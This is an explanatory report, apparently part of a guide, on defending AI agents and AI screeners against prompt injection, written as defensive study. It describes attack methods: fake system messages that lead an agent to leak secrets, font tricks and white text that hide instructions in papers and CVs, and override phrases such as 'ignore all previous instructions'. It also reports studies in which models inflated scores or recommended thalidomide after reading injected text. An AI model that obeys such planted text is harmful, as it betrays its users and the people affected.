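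A guarantee also requires the label-tracking software to be correct. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss an implicit flow, because it updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if a customer's bank balance is low. A high balance leaves the variable unchanged and wrongly labelled public, so the program can then reveal whether the balance is low by sending an email that depends on the variable's value. Attackers can't simply ask for such a program, because CaMeL's planner doesn't read their text.

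Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language for agents and a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that its labels control the flow of information. The proof covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. Their agent completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Such a proof shows that the software enforces its labels and policies, but not that those policies forbid everything an attacker might want.

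Nikolaou and colleagues check the program before any of it runs, which lets them enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring a security agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. Their software caught all seven unsafe plans they wrote, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the comparison shows what their check adds rather than how often either would catch a real mistake. CaMeL still has to check facts that are unknown until the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file.

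### Early products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The post describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A stranger's report contains a fake system message telling the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. If the agent reads the file, the software treats its context as private and either blocks the public comment or asks a person whether to allow it. This can keep the secret from getting out even if the main model is completely fooled.

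With GitHub, Microsoft also added labels to GitHub's MCP server and experimental policy checks to Copilot CLI, a coding assistant. The labels are coarse because they depend only on the repository. Content from public repositories is labeled public and untrusted, and content from private ones is labeled private and trusted, even if an employee copied it from outside. The checks don't yet cover every tool, or any other company's MCP server, and neither post reports how many attacks they have stopped in real use.

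### What the guarantee leaves out

Developers have to write the labels and policies. To connect another MCP server through Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to do three things for each tool: describe its output, write a function that carries labels from its inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy. A server with thirty tools requires ninety of these tasks, and mistakes are easy to miss. Microsoft warns that Agent Framework treats data from a tool the developer forgot to label as trusted and public. A stricter default would treat that data as untrusted but block more work.

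A label can also be wrong in a way no software would detect. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it sees a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines but showed the amounts, which were labeled trusted. The agent judged a transaction suspicious from its large amount alone and changed the password, which the policy allowed. But anyone who sends a payment chooses its amount, so a stranger might be able to trigger the change.

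Many useful tasks also need the document to choose the next step. The FIDES researchers classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks this way, mostly in banking and Slack. For example, a user might ask the agent to read a file and make the payments it describes. FIDES's policy requires it to block those payments once the planner has read the file, even though the user asked for them. CaMeL's planner can prepare for some of these cases by writing a program with branches, but a document may then determine which branch runs. If the program pays an invoice that "looks correct" and queries it otherwise, the invoice's author can't add a third option but can try to trigger the payment. A policy that also checks what the branch depended on could prevent this, but it would block payment of honest invoices too.

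When a policy blocks a legitimate action, the system usually asks the user to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues report a zero attack rate for AgentDojo, but they assume that the user rejects every malicious request and did not test this. Prudentia can reduce the number of requests by asking the user to endorse a document instead of approving each resulting action, so an email that lists ten tasks requires one decision instead of ten. Endorsing the email is riskier than approving a single action, because FIDES then treats everything in the email as trusted, including any instruction the user overlooked.

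CaMeL and FIDES assume that the user's request, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. Neither protects against a malicious tool description or a planning model that misinterprets a legitimate request.

Even when all those assumptions hold, the guarantee covers which actions run, not whether the text behind them is true. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* says an injection against the dual design "can only make an answer wrong". The plan then uses that answer. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The agent plans to take the supplier's bank account from the company's own records, read the amount from the invoice and make one payment. The invoice can't add a second payment or redirect the first, but it does supply the amount. The strict rule would block every such payment, honest or not, and a rule that accepts untrusted amounts would let the supplier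 name any figure. The company can solve this by comparing the amount with the original order. A recruiter who asks for a score for each CV has no such record, and the applicant wants to influence the plan's only step, scoring the CV.

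## When the decision itself is the sensitive output

A recruiter who asks a model to score CVs wants each CV to affect its score, and conference organizers who ask a model to review papers want each paper to determine its review. The document is the source and the verdict is the sink. The builder can't remove the path between them, because the system can't work without it. Taking away the model's tools doesn't help either, because a model that can only return a number from 0 to 100 can still return 95 in response to hidden instructions in a document.

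### What a label shows about a verdict

FIDES would label every score untrusted, because each one draws on an untrusted CV. A policy that blocks untrusted scores would therefore block all of them, leaving the recruiter with no screening system, while allowing them would let manipulated scores through. The label is correct, but it can't distinguish manipulated scores from fair ones because it is the same for every applicant.

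Permissions can stop malicious instructions in a CV from making the model email other applicants' details to a stranger, but they can't stop those instructions from influencing the score the model gives the applicant.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

Academic publishing has supplied the best-documented attempts to buy a verdict. In 2025 Nature and the Guardian reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, for instance in white text on a white background. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, recount these reports and add that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, classed such instructions as research misconduct for its 2026 edition. Most conferences now forbid them and reject a paper without review if they find one, according to Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*

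Authors have kept hiding prompts in their papers to get good reviews. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, searched a preprint for the word "Ignore" and found a tiny text box inside a figure, in the same colour as the graph, asking for a "balanced but ultimately good review". The journal version of that paper doesn't contain the box. Another paper appeared in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* with a hidden prompt still in it, and Taylor & Francis, the publisher, retracted it in November 2026. The publisher said that phrases such as "immediately write a positive review" breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Neither case shows that a prompt changed a review. Hidden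 prompts have also turned up in court filings. Techdirt's *prompt injection* page describes a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid injections in filings and, when caught, hid more.

Conference organisers have also used the technique to catch reviewers who break rules against using language models. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, assigned some of its 2026 reviewers, all of whom had agreed, to a policy that banned language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 for each paper and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair is below one in ten billion, so a review containing both phrases is strong evidence that a model wrote it.

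The organisers caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, and a person checked each one. They then rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. They calculated a 0.0001 chance of wrongly flagging even one review. In their tests shortly before the submission deadline, most frontier models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time.

### How much an injection moves an AI review

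Li and colleagues tested twelve models on 898 papers submitted to three machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2025. Each model reviewed every paper twice, once as submitted and once with a hidden instruction near the top to ignore earlier instructions and give only a positive review. The researchers hid the instruction with an altered font. A font matches each character code to a shape on the page, and theirs displayed the instruction's codes as a harmless copyright notice. A person saw the notice, but software that extracted the codes passed the instruction to the model.

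The effect was measured on papers that the model had scored below 8 out of 10. The table gives the range across the three conferences for the four models released in 2026 and for Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025.

| Model | Papers already at 8 or above | Lower scores that rose | Lower scores that reached 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3–12% | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0–1% | 8–22% | 0% |
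| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0–47% | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 in 10 or more at every conference | 36–78% | 25–68% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 52–86% | 74–79% | 63–71% |

A newer model is not necessarily safer. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, was the newest of the twelve models and among the easiest to steer. But the last column exaggerates the gap between models. The Gemini model gave most papers 8 or more without any injection, and the rest often needed only a small increase to reach 8. GPT-5.4 scored papers lower, so they needed larger increases. The rises for GPT-5.4 may also include some ordinary variation, because Li and colleagues did not test a version with a harmless sentence in the same place.

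Placement and wording also matter. In further tests on Gemini-3-Flash, an instruction at the end of the paper raised 91% of the lower scores, clearly more than one at the top or in the middle. Repeating the instruction gave no consistent benefit, and changing its wording had the largest effect. The best position also depends on the software around the model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a review system that truncates long papers, so an instruction hidden in the conclusion may never reach the model.

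GPT-5.4's resistance seems inconsistent with the success rate of over 80% that ICML's organisers found. The wording may explain the difference. Developers train models to resist phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", whereas a request to include two odd phrases sounds harmless, like the attacks that passed the detectors Biswas tested. This is only a guess, because the two teams tested different sets of models in different ways.

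A model that resists commands may still respond to flattering prose. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording only the abstract raised acceptance ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. In Li and colleagues' tests, no hidden instruction had raised a paper's score to 8 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The rewording cost about $1 and took five minutes for a ten-page paper, and the attacker did not need to know which model would review it. The strongest version of the attack succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original review recommended rejection.

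Yang and colleagues let their software edit more of the paper. It could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work and discussion, and rephrase the methods, but it could not change any data, figure, equation or result. It submitted each version to an AI reviewer and used the criticism to revise the paper, for up to eight rounds. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points, and 75% of papers gained at least one point. The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, all from 2025. Changing how the paper described its place in the field raised scores much more than polishing sentences. The reviewers also gave credit when a paper discussed a limitation as if it had been resolved, although the evidence had not changed.

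### Ranked applicants and medical advice

Experiments on CV screening have used older models, but they show how one applicant's injection affects the others. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) put ten invented CVs for an IT support job into one prompt and asked the model to rank them. In the first test, all ten applicants had five years' experience. The researchers added one sentence to one CV, either a compliment calling the applicant exceptionally well qualified or an instruction to rate the applicant above everyone else regardless of the CV's content.

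The average place in a list of ten is 5.5, so an attack that always puts the applicant first moves them up 4.5 places on average. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the compliment moved applicants up 4.2 places on average and the instruction 4.1. With GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, the compliment moved them up 0.6 places and the instruction 2.4.

In another test, half of the ten applicants had ten years' experience and the other half had five. With DeepSeek, a less experienced applicant who added the instruction rose by 6.5 places on average. If the model otherwise ranked the more experienced applicants first, the less experienced ones would start in eighth place on average, so the instruction would have moved them almost to the top.

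The benefit shrank as more applicants injected, and it nearly vanished once about 80% did. Baxi and colleagues conclude that screening is most vulnerable when manipulation is rare. That is true of the cheat's gain, but the honest applicants' loss goes the other way. Every place that one applicant gains, another loses. If *k* of *N* equally good applicants inject and the trick works perfectly, they take the top *k* places, so on average

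gain for each injector = (*N* − *k*)/2  loss for each honest applicant = *k*/2

If one of ten applicants injects, that applicant gains 4.5 places and each honest applicant loses half a place. If eight inject, each gains one place and the two honest applicants lose four places each. Baxi and colleagues did not measure the effect on honest applicants, so how close real models come to this limit is unknown.

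Medical advice can also do harm even when the model has no tools. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 216 simulated conversations with three small commercial models, half of them with an injection. Some injections contained invented research summaries or clinical guidelines. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection and in 4 of the 108 without one.

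The researchers then tested three larger models on one scenario, in which a pregnant patient asks about nausea and the injected text promotes thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in five of five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. Five attempts are too few for a reliable rate, since a model that fails 55% of the time would fail all five about one time in twenty. The attack also altered the patient's own message on its way to the model, rather than a document the model read. The study shows that such advice is possible, but provides little evidence of how often a 2026 model would give it after reading a hostile leaflet.

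### Four designs for a CV screener

Part of the damage in the ranking experiments comes from putting all the CVs in one prompt, where each applicant's text can affect how the model reads the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe four designs for a CV screener that differ mainly in how far one CV's influence can spread. The second has an optional extra step, which the table lists separately.

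| Design | How it works | What an applicant can still manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | One model reads all the CVs and answers the recruiter's questions | Their own rank, other applicants' ranks and the wording of every answer |
| Similarity search | A model turns the job requirements into search queries, and software returns the closest CVs | Their own rank, by matching the CV to the advertisement |
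| Similarity search with a summary | As above, but a model then reads the top CVs together and compares them | The whole comparison, if their CV reaches the top group |
| Separate readings (map-reduce) | A separate model call reduces each CV to fixed fields or a score, and a later step ranks the results | Their own fields or score |
| Filled-in template (dual LLM) | A model that sees no CVs writes a summary with blanks, and other models fill each blank from a single CV | The values drawn from their own CV, such as years of experience |

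In the first design, a CV could contain an instruction for the model to ignore everyone who had worked for a certain company. Reading each CV in a separate model call prevents this, because each call processes only one CV and its output can't contain a command. The template also protects written summaries. For example, a program calculates how many more years of experience the best candidate has than the next by subtracting one extracted number from the other. An injection can falsify one of those numbers but can't rewrite the sentence. Writing a good template takes the recruiter some effort.

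None of the designs stops applicants from raising their own rank. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that an applicant could achieve as much by sending a particularly good-looking CV. That comparison is fair when the model extracts facts, but less so when it returns a score. Recruiters can read the claims in a good-looking CV and question them at interview, but an injection can produce a score of 100 without adding any claims to check. Isolation also protects other applicants only from direct interference. If the company has ten interviews to give, an applicant who reaches tenth place through a manipulated score still takes an interview from somebody else.

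### Replacing a score with claims that someone can check

For this reason a builder gets more from extracting fields than from asking each isolated model for a score. Suppose the company decides in advance that

score = 5 × min(years, 10) + 20 × degree + 10 × min(skills, 3)

where *years* is relevant experience, *degree* is 1 or 0, and *skills* counts how many of the required skills the CV lists. An applicant with three years, no degree and two skills gets 15 + 0 + 20 = 35. An injection could make the model report ten years, a degree and three skills, for a score of 100. The applicant gets as far as by demanding full marks directly, but now there is a record of a degree that the CV doesn't mention. Software can require a quotation from the CV for each field, search for it in the text, and add up the dates of employment. The caps also limit what a single lie can earn, since forty claimed years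 count for no more than ten.

Fields suit some decisions better than others. Code can check whether a research paper reports its sample size, but nobody has a reliable formula for judging whether an idea is original or an argument is sound. A conference that reduced its reviews to fields would leave out much of what it wants reviewers to assess.

Extraction also doesn't stop manipulation through hidden text that contains no instructions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real CVs held by the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged about 1% for hidden text. In more than 90% of those, the hidden text contained no instructions, only lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Some of these CVs dated from 2019, before language models were common in hiring.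 The researchers suggest that screening software often sorts a CV into fields before scoring it, which discards a command such as "hire me" but keeps a hidden "10 years Python experience". A builder who extracts fields should therefore first remove any text a person can't see.

### Comparing the page with the text the model receives

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for this. The first applies simple rules, such as flagging text smaller than four points or nearly the same colour as its background, and then uses a language model to judge whether the hidden passage looks deliberate. The second uses a model that can read images to compare the rendered pages with the extracted text and identify words missing from the pages. Both detectors processed 62,029 of the CVs.

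| Flagged by | CVs | Genuine, among those a person checked |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 of 100 |
| Rules only | 276 | 60 of 100 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 41 of 85 |

General-purpose injection detectors did much worse. On a separate test set, PromptGuard found 5% of the hidden passages, because a list of skills looks like any other part of a CV once converted to plain text. The useful signal is that someone hid the words, regardless of their content.

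The true rate of hidden text could be well above 1%. The researchers checked 100 CVs that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text. But even if 3% of the passed CVs had contained some, a sample of 100 would have included no CVs with hidden text about 5% of the time. They also did not test whether any hidden passage changed a hiring decision.

The altered font that Li and colleagues used would probably get past the rules, because the text a person sees has a normal size and colour. Comparing an image of the page with the extracted words should reveal the mismatch, though neither team tested this. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, recommends the simpler precaution of extracting only what the page displays. For a PDF, a builder could turn each page into an image and run character recognition on it, so that the model receives roughly what a person would read. This removes the hidden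 words without anyone having to decide whether the applicant meant to deceive. However, character recognition makes mistakes, and it does not remove lies that are visible on the page.

Barach leaves visible lies to verification. A university can confirm a degree, and a former employer can confirm employment dates. These checks take time, so a company may run them only on its shortlist. When a shortlisted applicant fails, the company should go back to the next person on the list, or the lie will still have kept someone from getting an interview.

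### Rerunning the model, and letting it sort but not reject

When a detector flags a passage, the recruiter can score the CV again without it. If a CV scores 82 with a white-text paragraph and 61 without it, the paragraph added 21 points. Barach uses this comparison in a benchmark, counting an attack as successful if it raises the score by more than 10 points out of 100 over the clean version. A model may score the same CV slightly differently on different runs, so comparing averages is more reliable. Xu and colleagues showed that when a claim is repeated, its effect can stay hidden unless the recruiter removes every copy.

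The comparison shows whether a passage influenced the score, but not whether the passage was dishonest, because deleting an honest list of skills also lowers a score. It is most useful for finding past decisions that a hidden passage changed. For a new applicant, the company can skip the comparison and use the score based on the visible text.

Barach's main result deserves little weight. Marking the CV as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero. But the "model" was a short program written to ignore any instruction inside the marked text, which guaranteed that result. Barach acknowledges this and expects such markings to be only partly effective with real models.

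A company can also limit what a score decides. The model might set the order in which a recruiter reads the applications, while only a person can turn someone down. A successful injection would then only get an application read earlier. This works only if the recruiter reads every application. If there are 200 applicants and the recruiter has time to read 30, the ranking effectively rejects everyone below thirtieth place. The recruiter could instead read the top 20 and another 10 drawn at random from the remaining 180. Each of those 180 would have only about a 6% chance of being read, but over several rounds of hiring the random draws would show whether the model was ranking good applicants too low. Baxi and colleagues also recommend extra scrutiny near the cut-off, where a small change in score can change the outcome.

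### Injection, keyword stuffing and self-promotion

The compliment that Baxi and colleagues tested is harder to classify than a hidden command to approve a CV, which few people would defend. The compliment gives no instruction and lists no qualifications, and an applicant could print it visibly at the top of the page, yet it moved DeepSeek's ranking as much as the command did. *When AI reviews science* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI peer review, lists invisible prompts alongside stacked keywords, academic jargon and misleading conclusions. Yang and colleagues call their own rewriting an attack but acknowledge that it breaks no conference's rules, and Gal finds reworded abstracts hard to tell from ordinary editing.

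An organisation can at least write rules it can apply. It can ban hidden text, because software and a reader can confirm that the words are in the file but not visible on the page. It can penalise false claims when it has records to check them against. It can't sensibly ban persuasion, so it has to reduce its influence, for instance by relying less on free-form descriptions, as Baxi and colleagues suggest. Under these rules, a cheat must either hide the text, which detectors can spot, or leave it where a recruiter might read it. The only injections that escaped detection in Barach's tests were in plain view, so the rules deter cheats only if somebody looks at the page.

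Mistakes mostly hurt honest applicants. Of the 793 CVs that Zhang and colleagues' rule-based detector flagged in the comparison, about 110 were probably innocent. They made up one in seven of the flagged CVs, though fewer than one in 500 of the honest ones. Typical causes were decorative text, watermark fragments left by file converters, and unusual headers. Applicants may not know their CVs contain these things. An employer that rejected every flagged CV would turn away those 110 people and probably never notice. Barach expects such errors to affect some applicants more than others, since formatting depends on the tools and templates an applicant has. Barach advises sending flagged CVs to a person, with the evidence attached.

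A person can misread the evidence too. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, hid prompts in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026, much as ICML had done. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover, found a prompt in the first of his eight papers, blamed its authors, flagged the paper and initially rejected it. He withdrew the flag after finding prompts in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them online. A reviewer with only one paper might not have learned that the conference had added the prompt. The organisers say they tell reviewers who notice the prompts not to penalise the papers.

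## Choosing what a person must approve and what they are shown

In *human review*, a person examines a proposed action or decision and can change it before it takes effect. This helps only if the reviewer has the time and information to judge the case, whether it is a flagged CV, a payment or a message. If a company sends its reviewers everything, they can give each case only a few seconds, so the builder starts by choosing which cases to send.

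### Selecting the cases

OWASP advises builders to sort an agent's actions into risk tiers before deployment. Actions in the lowest tier run without human involvement. In the second tier, the software notifies the user, who can cancel the action. In the third, the user must approve the action, and in the highest, a person must start the task.

The builder can assign an action to a tier by starting from the harm and reversibility ratings in the source-to-sink analysis, then asking whether untrusted content could have influenced the action. Reversing an action also depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. A company can usually recover an overpayment to a regular supplier from the next invoice, but money sent to a fraudster's new account may be gone within hours.

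Taint labels can exempt actions from human approval if they drew only on trusted data, such as a rent payment that the finance director scheduled. In an invoice system, though, the labels alone would send almost every payment to a reviewer. The builder can reduce that number by checking untrusted values against an independent record. If the account and amount both match the company's own records, the invoice's author had little room to change the outcome.

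For a company that uses AI to handle invoices and job applications, the tiers might look like this:

| Proposed action | Possible harm | Can staff reverse it? | What an outsider could influence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an invoice for a clerk | Wasted time | Yes | The wording | No review |
| Pay £300 that matches an order, to an account on file | Small | Usually | Very little | Pay, and check a sample later |
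| Pay £9,000 with no matching order | Large | Often not | The amount and the reason | A person approves it first |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Very large | Often not | The new account | Only a person can start the change |
| Reject a job applicant | Large for the applicant | Only if somebody notices | The ranking | A person reconsiders the decision |

Ordinary software should decide which actions need a person's approval, using facts that the document's author can't set. OWASP warns against letting an agent assess its own risk, since a hostile document could distort that assessment too.

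Attackers can also look for the route with the least review. OWASP tells builders to watch for inputs that arrive outside office hours, in bulk or through trusted channels, where checks are often weakest. It also warns that review can erode without any attack, as when a busy team starts approving "low-risk" changes automatically and that category later grows to include serious ones.

### How selection changes the result

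Suppose a system proposes 10,000 actions a month, 20 of them hostile. If a person reviews every action for 10 seconds, this takes about 28 hours a month. If the reviewer catches 30% of the hostile actions, 14 get through.

The company could instead select 300 actions and spend five minutes on each, which takes 25 hours. If the selection includes 18 of the hostile actions and reviewers catch 80% of those, about 14 are stopped. The reviewers miss about four, and the two that nobody selected also get through, so about six pass in total. In general,

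hostile actions that pass = *H* × (1 − *s* × *c*)

where *H* is the number of hostile actions, *s* is the share of them that reaches a reviewer, and *c* is the share of those that the reviewer catches. A small *s* can cancel out a large *c*:

| Approach | Hours | Hostile actions reviewed | Hostile actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 10,000 | 28 | 20 | 14 |
| Review 300, good selection | 25 | 18 | about 6 |
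| Review 300, poor selection | 25 | 6 | about 15 |
| Review 300 chosen at random | 25 | 0.6 on average | between 19 and 20 |

With these catch rates, selective review does better than requiring approval for every action only if the selection includes at least eight of the 20 hostile actions. A company that selects badly gets a worse result than before, even though its reviewers are working much more carefully.

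The rates are invented, and real ones depend on the task and the reviewer. Whatever the catch rates, the good selection raises the share of hostile actions among those a person reviews from one in 500, when they must approve every action, to about one in 17. That should reduce *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention when most requests are harmless.

Counting actions also treats them as equally harmful. If the two unselected hostile actions are payments under a £500 limit, the company loses at most £1,000. If either could be for £40,000, the selection has not protected the company from a large loss, even though it found 90% of the attacks. A builder should therefore first cap what an unreviewed action can do, then use the reviewers' time for actions above the cap.

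### Five forms of review

A reviewer can do several different things with a selected case, and each form suits a different kind of output.

| Form | Suits | Works poorly when |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before an action | Payments, deletions and other actions with a few details to check | Requests are frequent, or the action has effects the screen doesn't show |
| A draft the user must send | Emails and posts whose intended content the user knows | The draft contains facts the user can't check |
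| Full reconsideration of a decision | Hiring, credit and other judgements about people | There are too many cases to read properly |
| A delay with a right to undo | Changes that staff can reverse and that somebody will notice | The action discloses information |
| Sampling afterwards | Frequent, low-value actions | Attacks are rare, or one success does serious harm |

**Confirmation** protects the company only if the action that runs is the one the person approved. OWASP recommends that the system create a token for each approval, which is a piece of data that other software can verify. The token is tied to the approver's identity, the exact details of the action and an expiry time. If a clerk approves a payment of £480 and the agent then submits £4,800, the amount doesn't match the token, so the payment software rejects the payment. For critical actions, OWASP recommends requiring approval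 from people in different roles and having a fixed policy, not the agent, determine which roles.

**A draft** requires more of the user, who can edit the text and has to send it personally. Microsoft uses drafts for email in Outlook. They work well for a message the user could have written unaided, because the user knows who should receive it and roughly what it should say. They work less well for a reply that quotes a figure from a 60-page report, because the user would have to find the figure in the report to check it.

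**Full reconsideration** means the reviewer returns to the evidence and reaches a decision, rather than checking whether the model's decision looks reasonable. OWASP warns that people who take no active part in a task lose the understanding they need to judge it, which makes it easy to give a badly informed "go ahead". One remedy is for the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the model's score. This saves little of the time the AI was meant to save, since reading 200 CVs for five minutes each takes nearly 17 hours.

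**A delay** helps only if somebody who would object hears about the action. If a fraudster asks a company to change a supplier's bank details, the company can hold the change for three days and phone the supplier on a number already in its records. The real supplier will then object. If nobody told the supplier, the delay would only postpone the theft. OWASP recommends a minimum delay for the highest-risk actions even after a person has approved them. It also counts an undo button as a form of oversight, which works for file edits but not for disclosures.

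**Sampling afterwards** measures how well the system works more than it prevents harm. Suppose the company checks 50 of the 9,700 actions it didn't select for review. If 5% of them contain errors, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If the selection missed 14 hostile actions, the sample has only about a 7% chance of including any of them. Finding no problems in the sample is therefore good evidence that mistakes are uncommon, but almost no evidence that the selection caught every attack.

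### What the reviewer needs

OWASP recommends that the review screen show the requested action, the reason for it, relevant earlier actions in the session, the likely impact and whether the action is reversible. For a powerful tool, it also recommends a dry run, which works out what the action would change without making the change. For example, a dry run could show a clerk that a command would alter 412 supplier records, which is more informative than the command alone.

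When an untrusted document lies behind the action, the reviewer also needs the origin of each value. For an invented payment, the screen might show this:

| Detail | Value | Where it came from | Company's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Hartley Paper Ltd | Supplier list | Matches |
| Account | Ending 4471 | Supplier list | Matches |
| Amount | £9,200 | Invoice, page 2 | Order is for £2,900 |
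| Reason for the difference | "Revised order agreed by phone" | Covering email | None |

The clerk can see that the sender supplied both the amount and the explanation for it, and that nothing in the company's records supports either. The sensible response is to ask the employee who placed the order. Without the last two columns, the clerk would see a known supplier, a known account and a plausible explanation.

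The reviewer should also be able to open the original document. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, similarly advises giving people who reconsider automated decisions "all relevant data and original facts" that the system used (*What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026; ADM means automated decision-making). Because a file may contain hidden text, the screen should also show the extracted text and highlight any words not visible on the page.

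Untrusted content can also shape the approval request, so ordinary software should build the request from the exact details of the action. OWASP says that agents must not frame their own requests for consent.

Reviewers need enough time to check what they are shown. A clerk with 10 seconds can't open an invoice, find the order and compare the two. OWASP suggests limiting how many approvals a person can give in a session and flagging sessions where the approval rate is far above normal. A high rate may only mean that most requests were legitimate, but it gives a manager a reason to check whether the reviewer was careless.

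The reviewer must also have the knowledge needed to judge the case. An accounts clerk can check a total, but only the buyer knows whether anyone agreed to a revised order by phone. Sending one question to the person who knows the answer is often better than sending the whole case to a general review team.

Finally, the reviewer must be free to refuse. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) quotes the ICO's advice that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. A manager who judges clerks by payments approved per hour undermines that confidence, whatever the written policy says. The ICO also wanted organisations' monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its outputs.

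### Why a model's summary is weak evidence

A reviewer with little time may rely on a summary that the model wrote. The same document shaped both the summary and the proposed action, so both can be wrong in the same way. If an invoice leads the model to treat a payment as due, the model will probably list it as due in the summary too.

How much a reassuring statement should change the reviewer's mind depends on how much more often it appears for honest actions than for hostile ones:

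odds of hostile after = odds before × P(reassurance if hostile) ÷ P(reassurance if honest)

Suppose the 300 selected actions, 18 of them hostile, are all payments, and the model's summary includes "amount matches the order" for 95% of the honest payments and, because of misleading invoices, for 90% of the hostile ones. About 268 honest and 16 hostile payments then carry this reassurance. Of these, 5.7% are hostile, barely below the 6% among all 300.

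Now suppose that software compares each amount with the order database instead. It passes 95% of the honest payments (a few have clerical errors) and 10% of the hostile ones. About two of the 270 payments that pass, or 0.7%, are hostile. The reviewer's screen could show the same words in both cases, but they are much stronger evidence when they come from the database comparison, because the invoice's author can't change that database.

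A second model that reads the same invoice can be misled by the same text, so its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent opinion. OWASP suggests using a judge model from a different model family to compare the user's intent with the proposed details. The judge is more useful if it sees only the request and those details. A summary of the document can still help a human reviewer find the relevant page, as long as the reviewer then reads that page.

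### What EU law requires

Human review of decisions about people is also a legal matter. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based only on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example.

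A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Adding a nominal human step doesn't exempt a decision from the article. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities required meaningful involvement, "not a token review".

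In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the recipient "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sent the score to lenders. It argued that the lenders made the decisions, but the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

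One practical reason for the CJEU's ruling was that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it. The judgment is about credit, but the same reasoning would probably cover a software supplier that scores job applicants for an employer who nearly always follows the scores.

An effect can be significant even when the company can reverse it. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, the authority's findings covered temporary as well as permanent deactivations, because a driver with a blocked account can't earn. Uber disputes part of this, saying it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually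 brief, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. It plans to appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. For builders, the case suggests that a right to undo an action may not be enough when the action affects someone's income.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but an early draft from the member states dropped that proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states agreed on their position in October 2026 and would next negotiate the final text with the other EU institutions.

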